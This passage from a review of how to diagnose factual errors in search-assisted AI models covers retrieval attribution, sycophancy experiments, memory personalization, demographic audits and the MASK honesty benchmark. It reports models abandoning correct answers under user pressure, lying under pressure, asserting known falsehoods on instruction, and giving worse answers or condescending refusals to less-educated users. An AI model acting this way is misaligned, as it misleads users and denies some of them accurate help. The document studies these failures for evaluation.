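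Both labels can mislead when a fact is outdated. If a model names Francis as pope from stored knowledge and an old page in the results also names him, RAGChecker attributes the error to the page. If no page names him, RAGChecker counts the error as a hallucination, even though the model learned the name from old training data rather than inventing it. Ru and colleagues validated the scores by asking people which answer they preferred in each of 280 pairs. This shows that the scores track answer quality, but not that the labels identify the causes of errors.

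*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that also needs no reference answer. A judge model assesses only whether the retrieved text supports a plausible, definite answer to the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 93% of 115 difficult examples correctly. Developers can use the method on live questions, but it can't detect an out-of-date source. A single page from 2023 that names Francis is sufficient context by this definition, so when the assistant repeats the name, the error looks like a failure to use good evidence. Adding a page that names Leo might even change the verdict to "insufficient", because contradictory text can count as insufficient.

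Adding documents in a rerun can also turn an "I don't know" into a wrong answer. In one comparison using this method, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer any of the questions without documents, but declined only 19% when it was given them, and some of the extra answers were wrong. An evaluator should therefore count abstentions separately.

To repair failures with less computation, Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, trained small models to read the record of a failed run, find the earliest faulty step and restart from there. The models classify each failure as a badly formatted answer, faulty reasoning over sufficient evidence, a good query that found nothing useful, or a misdirected query. Their labels matched those of a larger model, Qwen3.5-Plus, in 81% of 3,131 failures, but in only 62% of those that Qwen3.5-Plus attributed to misdirected queries. No humans labelled the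 failures, so the small models and Qwen3.5-Plus could share the same mistakes.

Qwen3.5-Plus traced about three quarters of the failures to missing evidence, almost the reverse of TREKTrace's result. Differences between the systems tested explain this better than the rule of stopping at the earliest fault. Jiao and colleagues studied models with about eight billion parameters that searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which seldom contains conflicting versions of a fact. The stopping rule explains little of the difference. It hides any distraction that would have followed a failed search, but Hu and colleagues' figures imply that 13 of GPT-5.4's 18 failures and 20 of Gemini's 26 involved no search fault.

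*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) also found retrieval to be the bottleneck, in this case for agents that remember past conversations. The researchers asked GPT-5 mini 1,540 questions about long conversations, once with the entries returned by a search of its memory and once without them. They compared both answers with the correct one and had a judge rate each entry's relevance. Across nine ways of storing and searching memories, retrieval failures affected 11% to 46% of all questions, while failures to use a relevant entry affected only 4% to 8%.

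The boundary between these categories is rough. An error counts as a failure of use if the system retrieved even one relevant entry, including when the question needed two. If the system lost a detail when it stored a conversation, the resulting error counts as a retrieval failure. Still, a gap this large probably comes from differences in the material. A memory of one conversation may lack the answer but usually holds few competing answers, whereas a web search for a fact that has just changed often returns several.

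### Removing passages to see what the answer depended on

Another kind of rerun takes evidence away. For a question X, a set of passages C and an answer Y, the score of passage cᵢ is

sᵢ = log p(Y | C, X) − log p(Y | C without cᵢ, X).

If removing a page lowers the probability of the answer "Francis" from 80% to 20%, the page's score is log(80/20), or about 1.4. *ContextCite* (2024) instead removes random groups of passages, between 32 and 256 times per answer, and fits a simple model that estimates how much each passage contributed. These methods don't need gold evidence, but they need the probability the model assigns to a given answer, which chat products don't normally show.

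Removing one copy of a fact may not change the answer if another copy remains. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured this with 157 facts that appear in long illustrated documents. In 41% to 56% of cases, hiding the passage marked as evidence left the answer correct, even though hiding every copy of the fact changed it. News stories have far more copies than the facts in those documents.

Removal is also a poor way to tell whether a claim came from a page or from stored knowledge, which is what an evaluator most wants to know about a stale answer. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested this on six models by measuring the probability that a claim taken from a passage scores higher than one taken from stored knowledge, where 0.5 is chance. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, and removing all of them scored between 0.62 and 0.75. ContextCite's method scored 0.51 on the one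 model tested. The suggested explanation is that removing a page withdraws support from every possible answer at once, so the model never has to choose between the page's answer and its own. Editing the page to give a third name, different from both answers, would force that choice.

Two extensions aim to use the scores better. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) ignores negative scores, converts the rest into shares of the total, and attributes the answer to a passage if its share is at least average. Some passage always has at least an average share, so this rule attributes the answer to the context whenever any removal lowers the probability, even slightly. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) also compares the full context with an empty one. This can show that an answer depends on the pages even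 when removing any one of them has little effect because others contain the same information.

### An earlier wrong answer in the conversation

A model's evidence also includes its own previous replies. Pagadala and colleagues asked four open-weight models difficult questions without any documents and recorded their wrong answers. They then asked again with passages that contained the correct answer, using the same passages in three versions of the conversation. One had no earlier answer, one stated the model's own wrong answer as a fact, and one had a user who was certain of that wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with having no earlier answer.

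| Model | The model had stated the wrong answer | The user insisted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −16.1 | −32.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.0 | −3.5 |

Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73% to 57% without any pressure from a user. A repeated error in a long chat is therefore not a sure sign of sycophancy, and an evaluator should also ask the question in a fresh conversation. The other three models barely changed, so the effect depends strongly on the model. The effect was also much larger when the passages were on topic but didn't contain the answer. In that case, 82% of the answers the four models committed to repeated their earlier confident claim.

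The larger drops in the last column can't be attributed to deference to the user alone, because the insisting message changed the speaker, the wording and the request together. In a separate experiment with search, the same hesitant sentence came from either the user or the assistant, and the wrong answer was equally common on average in both cases (interval ±6 points). The drops also include questions the model declined to answer. Of the questions gpt-oss had answered correctly with no earlier answer present, it declined to answer 34 when the user insisted and gave the user's answer to 19.

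Gold evidence can be supplied by putting the right page first in the search results or by putting the decisive passage directly into the conversation. The study's search records showed that the models often didn't open the right page even when it was the first result. Compared with putting the page first, putting the passage into the conversation raised Qwen3.5's accuracy by 35 points and Nemotron's by 18. Even then, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit in 19 of 51 runs and gave no answer.

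TREKTrace may label an error "randomness" when the model failed only because it didn't open a gold page. A gold page passes the retrieval test if it appears in the search results, even if the model never opened it. TREKTrace then reruns the question with instructions to answer from the listed pages, and allows up to 50,000 characters of a gold page but only 3,500 of any other. Given that text, the model may well answer both reruns correctly, and the error would then get the "randomness" label.

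### Chance and a changing web

Jiao and colleagues reran failed questions from scratch, without changing anything, as a baseline for their repair method. Between 7% and 17% of the new answers were correct, depending on the model and the type of agent. In one comparison, their method repaired 22% of failures and a plain rerun repaired 12%, so the diagnosis accounts for about ten of the 22 percentage points. Pagadala and colleagues repeated a search experiment with Qwen3.5 on a fixed collection of documents. Accuracy fell from 29% to 25%, and only about half of the first 50 pages the model retrieved were the same.

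Labels that depend on a single rerun can therefore be wrong. Suppose a model's search found the gold page, and the model answers the question correctly 70% of the time with or without distracting pages. A failure would then be labeled "interpretation" 30% of the time, "distraction" 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time, and "randomness" the other 49%. The "distraction" labels would be wrong, because the other pages had no effect. Ten reruns of each kind would show that the two success rates are about the same.

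However, chance probably doesn't explain Hu and colleagues' main result. Their figures imply that none of the 44 reviewed failures of GPT-5.4 and Gemini was classified as "randomness", whereas many would have been if chance alone were the cause. This reasoning doesn't hold if they left such cases out of the count.

Scoring rules can also create an apparent effect. In one small test by Pagadala and colleagues, a wrong hint seemed to lower the number of correct answers from 154 out of 400 to none. Every answer scored as wrong was correct but ended with a source marker, which the prompt had asked for but the scoring program didn't accept. The hint had changed only how often the model added the marker.

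A rerun on the live web can change more than the evaluator intends. Anyone who repeats the pope question a year later will find many more pages about Leo, so a correct answer then proves little about the original search. TREKTrace reuses the recorded addresses instead of searching again, but the pages at those addresses can change too, so the safest record includes the page text as the assistant received it.

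### The user's words in a rerun

Benchmark questions come without a conversation, so in TREKTrace's tests the distracting text always came from the web. In real use it may come from the user. Suppose someone remarks that Francis is pope, and the assistant then names Francis although its search returned a page about Leo. The label would depend on what the evaluator does with the remark:

- If both reruns leave it out, the model may answer correctly twice, and the error counts as "randomness".
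- If both reruns keep it and the model defers to the user even with the gold page alone, the label is "interpretation".
- If the model resists the remark when it has one clear page but gives in once old pages are added, the label is "distraction".

If the user's remark had put Francis's name into the query, so that only old pages came back, the error would have been labeled "pre-retrieval". An error caused by tailoring to the user can therefore get any of four labels, none of which refers to the user. To determine the remark's effect, the evaluator has to run both evidence conditions with and without it.

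## Experiments that change the user and keep the question

To find out whether an error depends on the user, an experimenter keeps the question fixed and changes the information the assistant has about the person asking. The change can be a remark in the message, a history of earlier conversations, or a sign of the person's education, nationality or politics. Nearly all published experiments of this kind use textbook questions or long-settled facts, so they are better evidence of why models defer to users than of how often this causes errors about recent news.

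### The same claim from different people

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) shaped much of this research. It traced sycophancy partly to RLHF, because both people and reward models gave higher ratings to answers that agreed with the user. Many later researchers therefore described sycophancy as an attempt to win approval.

If that is right, it should matter that the claim is the user's own. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested this in October 2026 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. They used hard multiple-choice questions on academic subjects from MMLU-Pro, keeping those that each model answered correctly unaided. To each question they added one sentence supporting the wrong option that another model had judged most plausible. The sentence presented the answer as the user's own belief ("I believe the answer is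 C") or attributed it to a friend, a professor, a textbook or several independent sources. In another version, the model called a lookup tool, which returned the wrong option.

Every kind of source led the models to abandon correct answers, but a professor, a textbook or a tool did so far more often than the user. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate (20%, 50% or 90% correct). When the user and a professor backed different wrong options, a model that changed its answer usually chose the professor's option, often by a large margin. The user had more influence than a friend, although neither offered any support for their answer. This is the only result here that suggests the models give the user special weight, but it could also arise because a friend's remark reaches the model second-hand.

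The lookup tool is the most relevant source for an assistant that searches. The models were especially ready to accept a wrong answer from it, and most were nearly as ready when the user only said that a tool had returned the answer. An assistant that trusts search results this much would probably resist a mistaken user once it had found a current page, but it would also probably repeat an outdated page with little resistance. A real search complicates both predictions because it returns several pages that may disagree, whereas the tool in the experiment returned one bare answer.

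### Hiding the answer from the user

Because the user reads the answer, a model might agree with the user for reasons unrelated to evidence. To test this, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would ever see it. In both cases, the instructions said that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both conditions.

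The experimenters ran two checks in case the models had ignored the instructions. First, they asked the models who would receive the answer and what determined the score. Second, they added a small game to the factual question. In one version, choosing RELAY scored 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE scored 0.4 points either way. A model that had identified its audience would pick RELAY when the user could see the response and SAFE when only the grader could. In two other versions, SAFE scored more in both situations, which would reveal a model that picked RELAY whenever the user was present. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that the models could identify their audience and act on that information.

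This is good evidence that the models weren't calculating the user's reaction as they answered, but weaker evidence about approval in general. Both sets of instructions ruled out any reward for pleasing the user, so the test compared an audience that couldn't affect the score with no audience at all. The answer was a single letter, so the models couldn't soften or hedge it as people do to spare each other's feelings. The test also can't detect a trained habit of agreeing.

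### Why resisting users can mean resisting corrections

If deference to users is part of a wider readiness to accept claims, a model that resists users should also resist better sources. To test this, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad added questions that the models had got wrong, which made up half of the set, and paired each with a claim for the right answer. Opus 5 adopted that answer 21% of the time when the claim came from the user, and only 27% when it came from a source that the prompt described as reliable. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

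In the second comparison, Opus 5 also rejected most well-supported claims, including ones that would have corrected its mistakes. An evaluator who measured only deference to users would miss this and call it much the better model. A model may have good reason to overrule a professor on a question it can work out for itself, but rejecting well-supported claims would do more harm when the question is one it can't work out, such as who became minister last month.

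The models might differ only because Opus 5 is more confident in its answers. To rule this out, the experimenters also compared each model with itself, before and after an instruction not to be too agreeable. The instruction mentioned only the user, but it reduced deference to both the user and reliable sources. Across the frontier models, the two reductions correlated at 0.87.

The experimenters then looked for a common cause inside two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They collected 512 cases in which each model had given way to a user and estimated how removing each weight would affect the sycophantic answer. For a weight w, the estimate is

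−w × ∂ℓ/∂w,

where ℓ is the model's loss on that answer, which is higher when the answer is less likely. A large positive value means that setting w to zero should make the sycophantic answer less likely. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero. That is about one weight in ten million.

On new questions with the same kinds of remark, Llama gave in to the remark 38% of the time, down from 57%, and Qwen 29%, down from 51%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size changed almost nothing, and the models' scores on reading, knowledge and coding tests stayed close to the originals. But both models also became less responsive to experts, textbooks and tools, none of which appeared in the examples used to choose the weights.

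The removal weakened useful updating more than sycophancy in Llama, but less in Qwen. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad measured how far a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it supported (log(p/(1 − p)) for an answer with probability p). In Llama, the removal weakened the effect of a user's false claim by 35% and the effect of a reliable source's correction by 53%. In Qwen, it weakened the effect of the false claim by 42% and the effect of the correction by 25%. A more selective repair may therefore be possible in some models.

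When the experimenters chose weights using only claims from reliable sources, 39% of Llama's and 30% of Qwen's were the same as before. A selection based on recalling facts, with no claims in the prompt, shared about 1%. This is strong evidence of a shared mechanism, but its function is less certain. The original and reliable-source selections both used multiple-choice prompts with a sentence supporting or doubting an option, so some of the shared weights may only help the model pick up an option named in the text. The fact-recall comparison can't rule this out because its prompts contained no such sentence.

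*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in four small open-weight models trained to withstand pressure. After the model's first answer, the user either suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" or supplied a reference note that supported the right one. Training Llama 3.1 8B to keep its correct answers reduced unwarranted changes by 33 percentage points on a fact-checking set, but it also reduced warranted corrections by 49 to 54 points. Training models both to resist unwarranted changes and to accept warranted corrections helped, but each model failed to improve on both in one to three of the four question sets.

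The trade-off was milder on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things (for example, a musician's occupation). Of the four sets, it is the most like asking who holds an office. Training for both goals made three of the four models give way less on PopQA, by 18 to 47 points, and accept more corrections from the reference note, by 4 to 14 points. The fourth, Qwen3 8B, rarely gave way before training and became slightly worse. Developers may therefore be able to improve both behaviours on short factual questions, at least in small models.

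### Approval or misjudged evidence

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad read these results as a failure to weigh evidence, in which the user is just one of the people making assertions. Shapira is also the first author, with Benadè and Procaccia, of the rival account, in which training for approval causes the problem. They note that sycophancy often increases after training on human preferences, which is supposed to make models behave better. In their experiments, reward models commonly scored agreement above correction, and optimising for those rewards changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

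Their mathematics also covers a case with no further training, in which a developer has a model write several answers and shows the user only the one with the highest reward. If sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones, this selection makes them more common in what the user sees. Generating more answers to choose from strengthens the effect.

The table sets out what each account predicts, with separate columns for seeking approval while answering and for a trained habit of agreeing.

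| Test | Misjudged evidence | Approval sought while answering | Agreement as a trained habit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare claim comes from the user instead of a friend | Little difference | More effect | More effect | Somewhat more effect |
| The user can't see the answer | No change | Less effect | No change | Little or no change |
| The user states a wish instead of a belief | Little effect | Strong effect | Strong effect | Strong effect in two small models |
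| Developers train the model to resist pressure | It also accepts fewer corrections | It still accepts corrections | It still accepts corrections | It often accepts fewer corrections |

The third row comes from a test that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad used to see whether the pruned models also resisted unfamiliar kinds of pressure. The user wrote things like "I really want the answer to be C" or "I'd be pleased if you said C". A wish isn't evidence about chemistry, so a model that only misjudged evidence should have ignored it. Before pruning, wishes made Llama give way 58% of the time, about as often as stated beliefs did. Qwen gave way to 74% of the wishes and 51% of the beliefs.

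An instruction to avoid being overly agreeable made the models give way less often to users' wishes, but had a smaller effect on how often they gave way to users' beliefs. In Llama, giving way to wishes fell from 58% to 4%, and giving way to beliefs from 57% to 22%. In Qwen, the rates fell from 74% to 42% for wishes and from 51% to 48% for beliefs. This suggests two components, a readiness to please that a model can largely switch off when told to, and an excessive trust in assertions that it can't. The wishes might also have worked as instructions, since "please let it be C" is close to a request. The hidden-audience test used only stated beliefs, and repeating it with wishes would be a good way to tell whether a model is following a request or trying to please.

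Ma and colleagues have a result that fits the evidence account better. When they presented their reference notes as the user's own opinion, with "I think" in front, all four models accepted fewer corrections on average, by 7 to 15 points. A model that mainly wanted to agree with the user should have accepted more. (On one set, about common misconceptions, the models did accept slightly more.)

The two accounts partly answer different questions, one about what happens when the model reads a claim and the other about how it came to read claims that way. People usually like answers that use what they have said, so preference training may have taught models to trust everything in the prompt a little too much. For factual questions that come with a stated belief, the evidence now favours misplaced trust over a wish to please at the moment of answering, but the origin of that trust is still open.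 A more direct test would compare one model's responses to the same claim from a user and from a stranger, before and after preference training. If training mainly increases the user's influence rather than the stranger's, approval is the better explanation.

These two accounts may not apply to other kinds of flattery. The pruning that reduced factual sycophancy had no consistent effect on how generously the models judged poems and arguments, or on how readily they endorsed a user's conduct in a personal dispute. Making a model harder to mislead about facts therefore won't necessarily make its criticism more candid.

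### What the system remembers about the user

An assistant with a memory can tailor an answer even when the current message contains no opinion. Sun and colleagues built a question set called PFQABench to measure this. The set combines long chat histories for 500 users with factual questions that require linking two or more facts. For each user, a program looked for questions that resembled the topics of past conversations but couldn't be answered from them. The set has 500 such questions, one per user, and 500 personal questions that do require the history. Sun and colleagues used half of each kind for testing and half for training the repair method.

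Sun and colleagues tested three open-weight models with four ways of supplying the history, such as retrieving old chats or summarising them in a profile. The models answered between 9% and 40% of the factual questions correctly, and they did worse as more of the history went into the prompt. The main results include no score for the same models without any history, so they don't directly show how much the history lowered accuracy. The repair method detects when the history seems to be distorting a factual answer and removes the history's effect inside the model. Its strictest version raised the scores to between 58% and 86%, which gives a rough idea of the loss.

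This large difference may have little to do with pleasing the user. All four personalised prompts told the model to answer from the chat history or from a summary of it, but the designers had picked questions that the history couldn't answer, so a model that followed this instruction would fail. The automatic judge also marked answers only as right or wrong, so "your chats don't mention this" counted the same as a false name. A fairer comparison would supply the history without telling the model to rely on it, and would count abstentions separately.

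The same problem affects the experiment on learning. Two small models, in place of human learners, played students who questioned a larger model until they thought they understood a topic, then answered a test question. Across eight pairings of student and teacher, students with a personalised teacher scored 10.5% lower on average. But the ordinary teacher was told to be factual, give detail and explain step by step as if to a beginner, while the personalised teacher was told to answer concisely from the chat history. Students might well learn less from a short answer, whatever the teacher knows about them.

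*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller losses. It compares answers given with no user information, with a profile, with retrieved memories, and with both. The profiles include details such as age, profession, health and preferences. On questions of arithmetic, common sense and academic knowledge, a profile lowered accuracy by at most 4.3% in the three models with reported scores. These questions don't depend on the user, and they weren't chosen for resembling the user's chats. The gap between this result and the apparent losses on PFQABench probably reflects the choice of questions and the instructions more than differences between the models.

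Opinions changed much more easily than factual answers. When Wang, Wu and colleagues reversed a preference in the profile, 95% of the responses in one test of sycophancy switched to the opposite side. Evaluators will therefore see far more tailoring when they ask a personalised assistant for opinions than when they ask it for facts, and shouldn't use its opinions to estimate how much it tailors facts.

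A memory can also be wrong or out of date. Say a user planning a trip to Rome in March 2025 mentioned Pope Francis, and the assistant saved a note that Francis is pope. If the assistant names Francis that June because of the note, the error counts as tailored under the formula, since the answer would have been right without the user information. But the note works like any other old document, and the remedy is to date such notes and let them expire. An evaluator can distinguish this error from a more worrying kind of tailoring by correcting that one note and leaving the rest of the history alone. If the answer becomes right, the fault was in the memory store. If the assistant still names Francis because the history is full of admiration for him, the error is of the more worrying kind.

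Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MEMGUARD*, traced errors of the first kind to the stage where they began. In their example, a user says a friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. The system stores the general claim that ibuprofen is effective for headaches and drops a warning about asthma. When the original conversation didn't contain the answer but the system gave one anyway, 98% of the errors began with what the system had written into memory. When the conversation did contain the answer, 64% began with a failure to retrieve the right entry. Ha and colleagues assigned each error to the earliest stage that failed, so the figures leave out any later faults in the same answer. Their questions were about past conversations, and the proportions may be quite different for news.

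### Who the user appears to be

An assistant can tailor its answers to a user even if the user has never given an opinion. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography before each multiple-choice question and varied the person's education, English proficiency and country. They tested GPT-4, the Claude Opus of 2024 and Llama 3 8B on school science and common misconceptions. All three models were less accurate on the misconception questions for people who wrote in non-native English, and accuracy dropped most for those who also had little schooling.

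In one experiment, the biographies were nearly identical except for education and country. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the science questions.

| Model | No biography | US, high education | Iran, high education | US, low education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 96 | 95 |
| Claude Opus | 96 | 94 | 95 | 92 | 69 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89 | 67 | 77 | 74 | 66 |

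Claude's 69% for the less educated Iranian user stands out. Country alone made little difference for well-educated users, except that in a separate test Claude did somewhat worse for Iranian doctoral students and slightly better for Chinese ones. GPT-4's results hardly varied here.

Llama's row shows why an evaluator needs a second biography as the baseline. Its accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the biography described a well-educated American, so using the score without a biography as the baseline would suggest discrimination against almost everybody. With a different set of biographies, adapted from those of real doctoral students, Llama scored about 90% for Americans, Iranians and Chinese alike. The text of the biography evidently affected Llama's accuracy more than the person's country did.

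Some of the lost accuracy came from refusals, which lowered the score as much as wrong answers did. Claude refused 11% of questions from less educated foreigners, compared with 4% when there was no biography. It declined to discuss bombs with a user described as a Russian villager, but without a biography it correctly answered that nuclear bombs release much of their energy as heat. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in 44% of the refusals to less educated users that they examined.

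Some of Claude's replies suggest that role-play is another cause. Asked about investing, Claude answered as the person in the biography: "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." It seems to have taken the biography as a part to play, and a villager in a story might well not know about inflation. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that preference ratings from people with little expertise and bias in the training data both contribute, but their experiment doesn't separate those causes from role-play. These errors aren't factual sycophancy, because the biographies stated no belief about the question.

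Newer audits vary the user's politics. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. The imaginary users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT mirrored every user, Google's Gemma refused to answer anyone, and Grok accommodated only conservatives. Claude answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, though it didn't adopt their position.

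On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position for every user, while Grok accommodated some users, climate sceptics the most. The other five can also tailor their answers, since all six went along with users on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda also found that Grok's behaviour changed between versions 3 and 4.3, and the newer version no longer accommodated liberals on abortion, so an audit of this kind goes out of date with the next release.

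*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reached a similar result for ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions. After researchers entered statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, ChatGPT adjusted its replies to requests for opinions and advice on other subjects. Timoneda's result on climate change is more relevant to facts and is fairly reassuring, but models have been trained on an enormous amount of text about that fact. They have no such protection against tailoring their answers about a recent event, such as a minister's resignation last week.

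### How far this carries over to recent facts

No published experiment appears to vary the user while an assistant searches the live web for a recent fact. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) comes closer than most, because it takes its questions from real search queries and gives the user both correct and incorrect beliefs. It also tracks whether a belief makes a model uncertain about an answer it had right, which a count of wrong answers would miss. Pagadala and colleagues' experiment, which attributed the same hesitant suggestion to the user or the assistant, did involve search, but it used open-weight models and questions that weren't about recent changes.

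The rates from textbook questions are therefore a poor guide to how often a user's remark spoils an answer about the news, partly because the model's confidence may differ. A remark as informative as the one in the earlier example of the new minister should overturn any answer to which the model assigns less than 80% probability. A model that can derive an answer in chemistry should be well above that level, so changing its answer is a clear mistake. A model without search may be well below it for a fact from the last weeks of its training data. It would probably change its answer more often there, and with better reason, because the user has lived through months that the training data doesn't cover.

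Search, by contrast, should reduce the user's influence. The models trusted tools and textbooks more than users, so an official page with a date should usually outweigh a user's remark. But the remark can also shape the search query and determine which pages the model sees, which none of the textbook experiments allowed. The main findings are therefore more likely to carry over in direction than in size. Models very likely still trust credible sources more than bare assertions, and training them to resist pressure very likely still risks making them reject valid corrections.

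An experimenter could measure both routes by saving two sets of search results for each question, one retrieved with the user's remark in the model's context and one without it. The model would then answer the question from each set, with and without the remark in its context. The error rates below are invented.

| | Remark hidden when the model writes | Remark visible when the model writes |
|---|---|---|
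| Results from a search without the remark | 10% | 14% |
| Results from a search with the remark | 26% | 30% |

In this example, the remark raises the error rate by 20 points, 16 through the search and 4 through the writing. The fix for most of these errors would be better queries, and training the model to stand up to users would help little. If most of the increase came through the writing instead, the experimenter could then keep the pages the same and either attribute the remark to a stranger or hide the answer from the user.

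## Testing whether the model held the right answer

If a user's remark changes a model's answer, the model may have had the right answer and withheld it, or it may never have had a firm answer. Evaluators try to tell which happened by asking again without the remark, reading the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and examining the model's internal computations.

### Asking without pressure

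MASK, the benchmark that Ren and colleagues published in March 2025, compares what a model states under pressure with what it states when nothing is at stake. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with one part left open, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has four steps:

1. The model receives a pressure prompt, in which a false statement would serve some goal. It might have to write a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass.
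2. In separate conversations, the model answers a neutral question about the proposition three times.
3. If those answers agree and the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, the model also answers two related questions. A contradiction at either stage means that it has "no belief".
4. A judge model converts each reply into a value for the open part, and a program compares the values.

A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it differs from the model's neutral answer, and the honesty score is the share of examples without a lie. A separate accuracy score compares the neutral answer with the truth, so a model that sincerely gets the poverty rate wrong gets a lower accuracy score but not a lower honesty score. In a sample of 150 examples, the automatic verdict matched the verdict based on human labels 86% of the time.

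The table gives some of the 2025 results, in percent.

| Model | Lied | Openly honest | Evasive or no belief | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0 | 14.2 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5 | 21.8 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6 | 47.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1 | 13.9 | 73.0 | 23.0 |

The tiny Llama model has the best honesty score of the four, at 87%, because it rarely had a consistent answer to contradict or rarely gave a definite response. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but lied more. The correlation between computing power and lying weakened when Ren and colleagues left out examples where the model had no belief, so part of it came from small models more often lacking a belief to contradict.

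Some later models do far better. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, based on 500 unpublished examples, lists honesty scores of up to 96%. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82%. In *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of an independent replication, most of the seven newer models followed the old pattern, but two were highly accurate and also much more honest than expected from their training compute.

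Newer models aren't always more honest, though. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's test report on Claude Mythos Preview, says the model beat earlier Claude models on nearly every honesty measure. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 describes that model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 more often obeyed instructions to assert things it knew were false, when it judged them fairly harmless. A lie on MASK can therefore come from following instructions or playing a role, without any wish to please the reader.

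### Keeping the search results fixed

MASK's procedure would give the wrong result if used unchanged on the pope question. In June 2025, a model with search turned off would probably have answered "Francis" every time, so MASK would treat that as its belief. It would then count the model as lying if it searched, read about Leo and told the user he was pope, and as honest if it ignored the page and said Francis.

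The neutral question therefore has to come with the same search results as the original one. The evaluator saves the text the model received in the failed run and has the search tool return it again. The date and instructions stay the same, and the evaluator removes only the user's remark, history and memories. The table shows how to interpret some possible outcomes.

| Search off | Saved results, no user information | Saved results, user's remark | Likely explanation |
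|---|---|---|---|
| Francis | Leo | Francis | The model could get the right answer from the pages, and the remark overturned it |
| Francis | Francis | Francis | The pages lacked the answer, or the model didn't use them |
| Leo | Francis | Francis | Old pages overrode current stored knowledge |
| Francis | Leo in some runs, Francis in others | Francis | The model had no stable answer for the remark to overturn |

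Only the first row supports the claim that the model had the right answer but gave a different one. In the second row, the user's remark may still have contributed to the error by shaping the query that produced those pages.

About a quarter of the examples in MASK resemble this set-up, in that the instructions give the model the facts and then encourage it to tell the user something else. Ren and colleagues ask no belief questions for these examples and assume that the model knows what its instructions say. That assumption is reasonable for a short statement of fact but unsafe for web pages, since Qwen3 8B sometimes accepted an outdated claim about an athlete even when the current Wikipedia page was in its prompt.

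The related questions need adapting too. In the pope example, an evaluator could ask which country the current pope comes from and when he took office. A model that names Leo but says he comes from Argentina has mixed up two popes, so its neutral answer is a poor baseline. A control with pages that don't contain the answer is also useful, because a model that names Leo after reading pages that never mention him didn't learn the name from those pages. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), which proposes a measure of honesty based only on behaviour, includes questions about a value missing from the supplied document.

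A harder problem is that the user's remark may change the model's belief. Ren and colleagues therefore excluded prompts that offer new evidence, but a confident claim about last week's news does offer new evidence. One of their follow-up tests suggests a partial solution. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they asked it whether its statement had been true, in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its replies agreed with MASK's verdict in 84% of the cases that MASK had labelled as honest or as lies.

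An evaluator could similarly let the assistant name Francis, then ask it to write a one-line encyclopedia entry from the same pages. If it writes "Leo", the user's remark changed what it told the user more than what it took from the pages. "Francis" would be harder to interpret, because the model might have accepted the user's claim or might be repeating its own earlier answer, as Nemotron did without user pressure.

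### Reading the stated reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this sometimes reveals the cause of an error when the wrong answer alone would not. Reasoning such as "the results say Leo, but the user loves Francis, so I won't correct them" would be strong evidence that the model tailored its answer to the user. "The results say Leo, but they may come from a fictional scenario" would suggest that it distrusted the search results. "The user says it is Francis, and they may have newer information" would show that it treated the user's claim as evidence.

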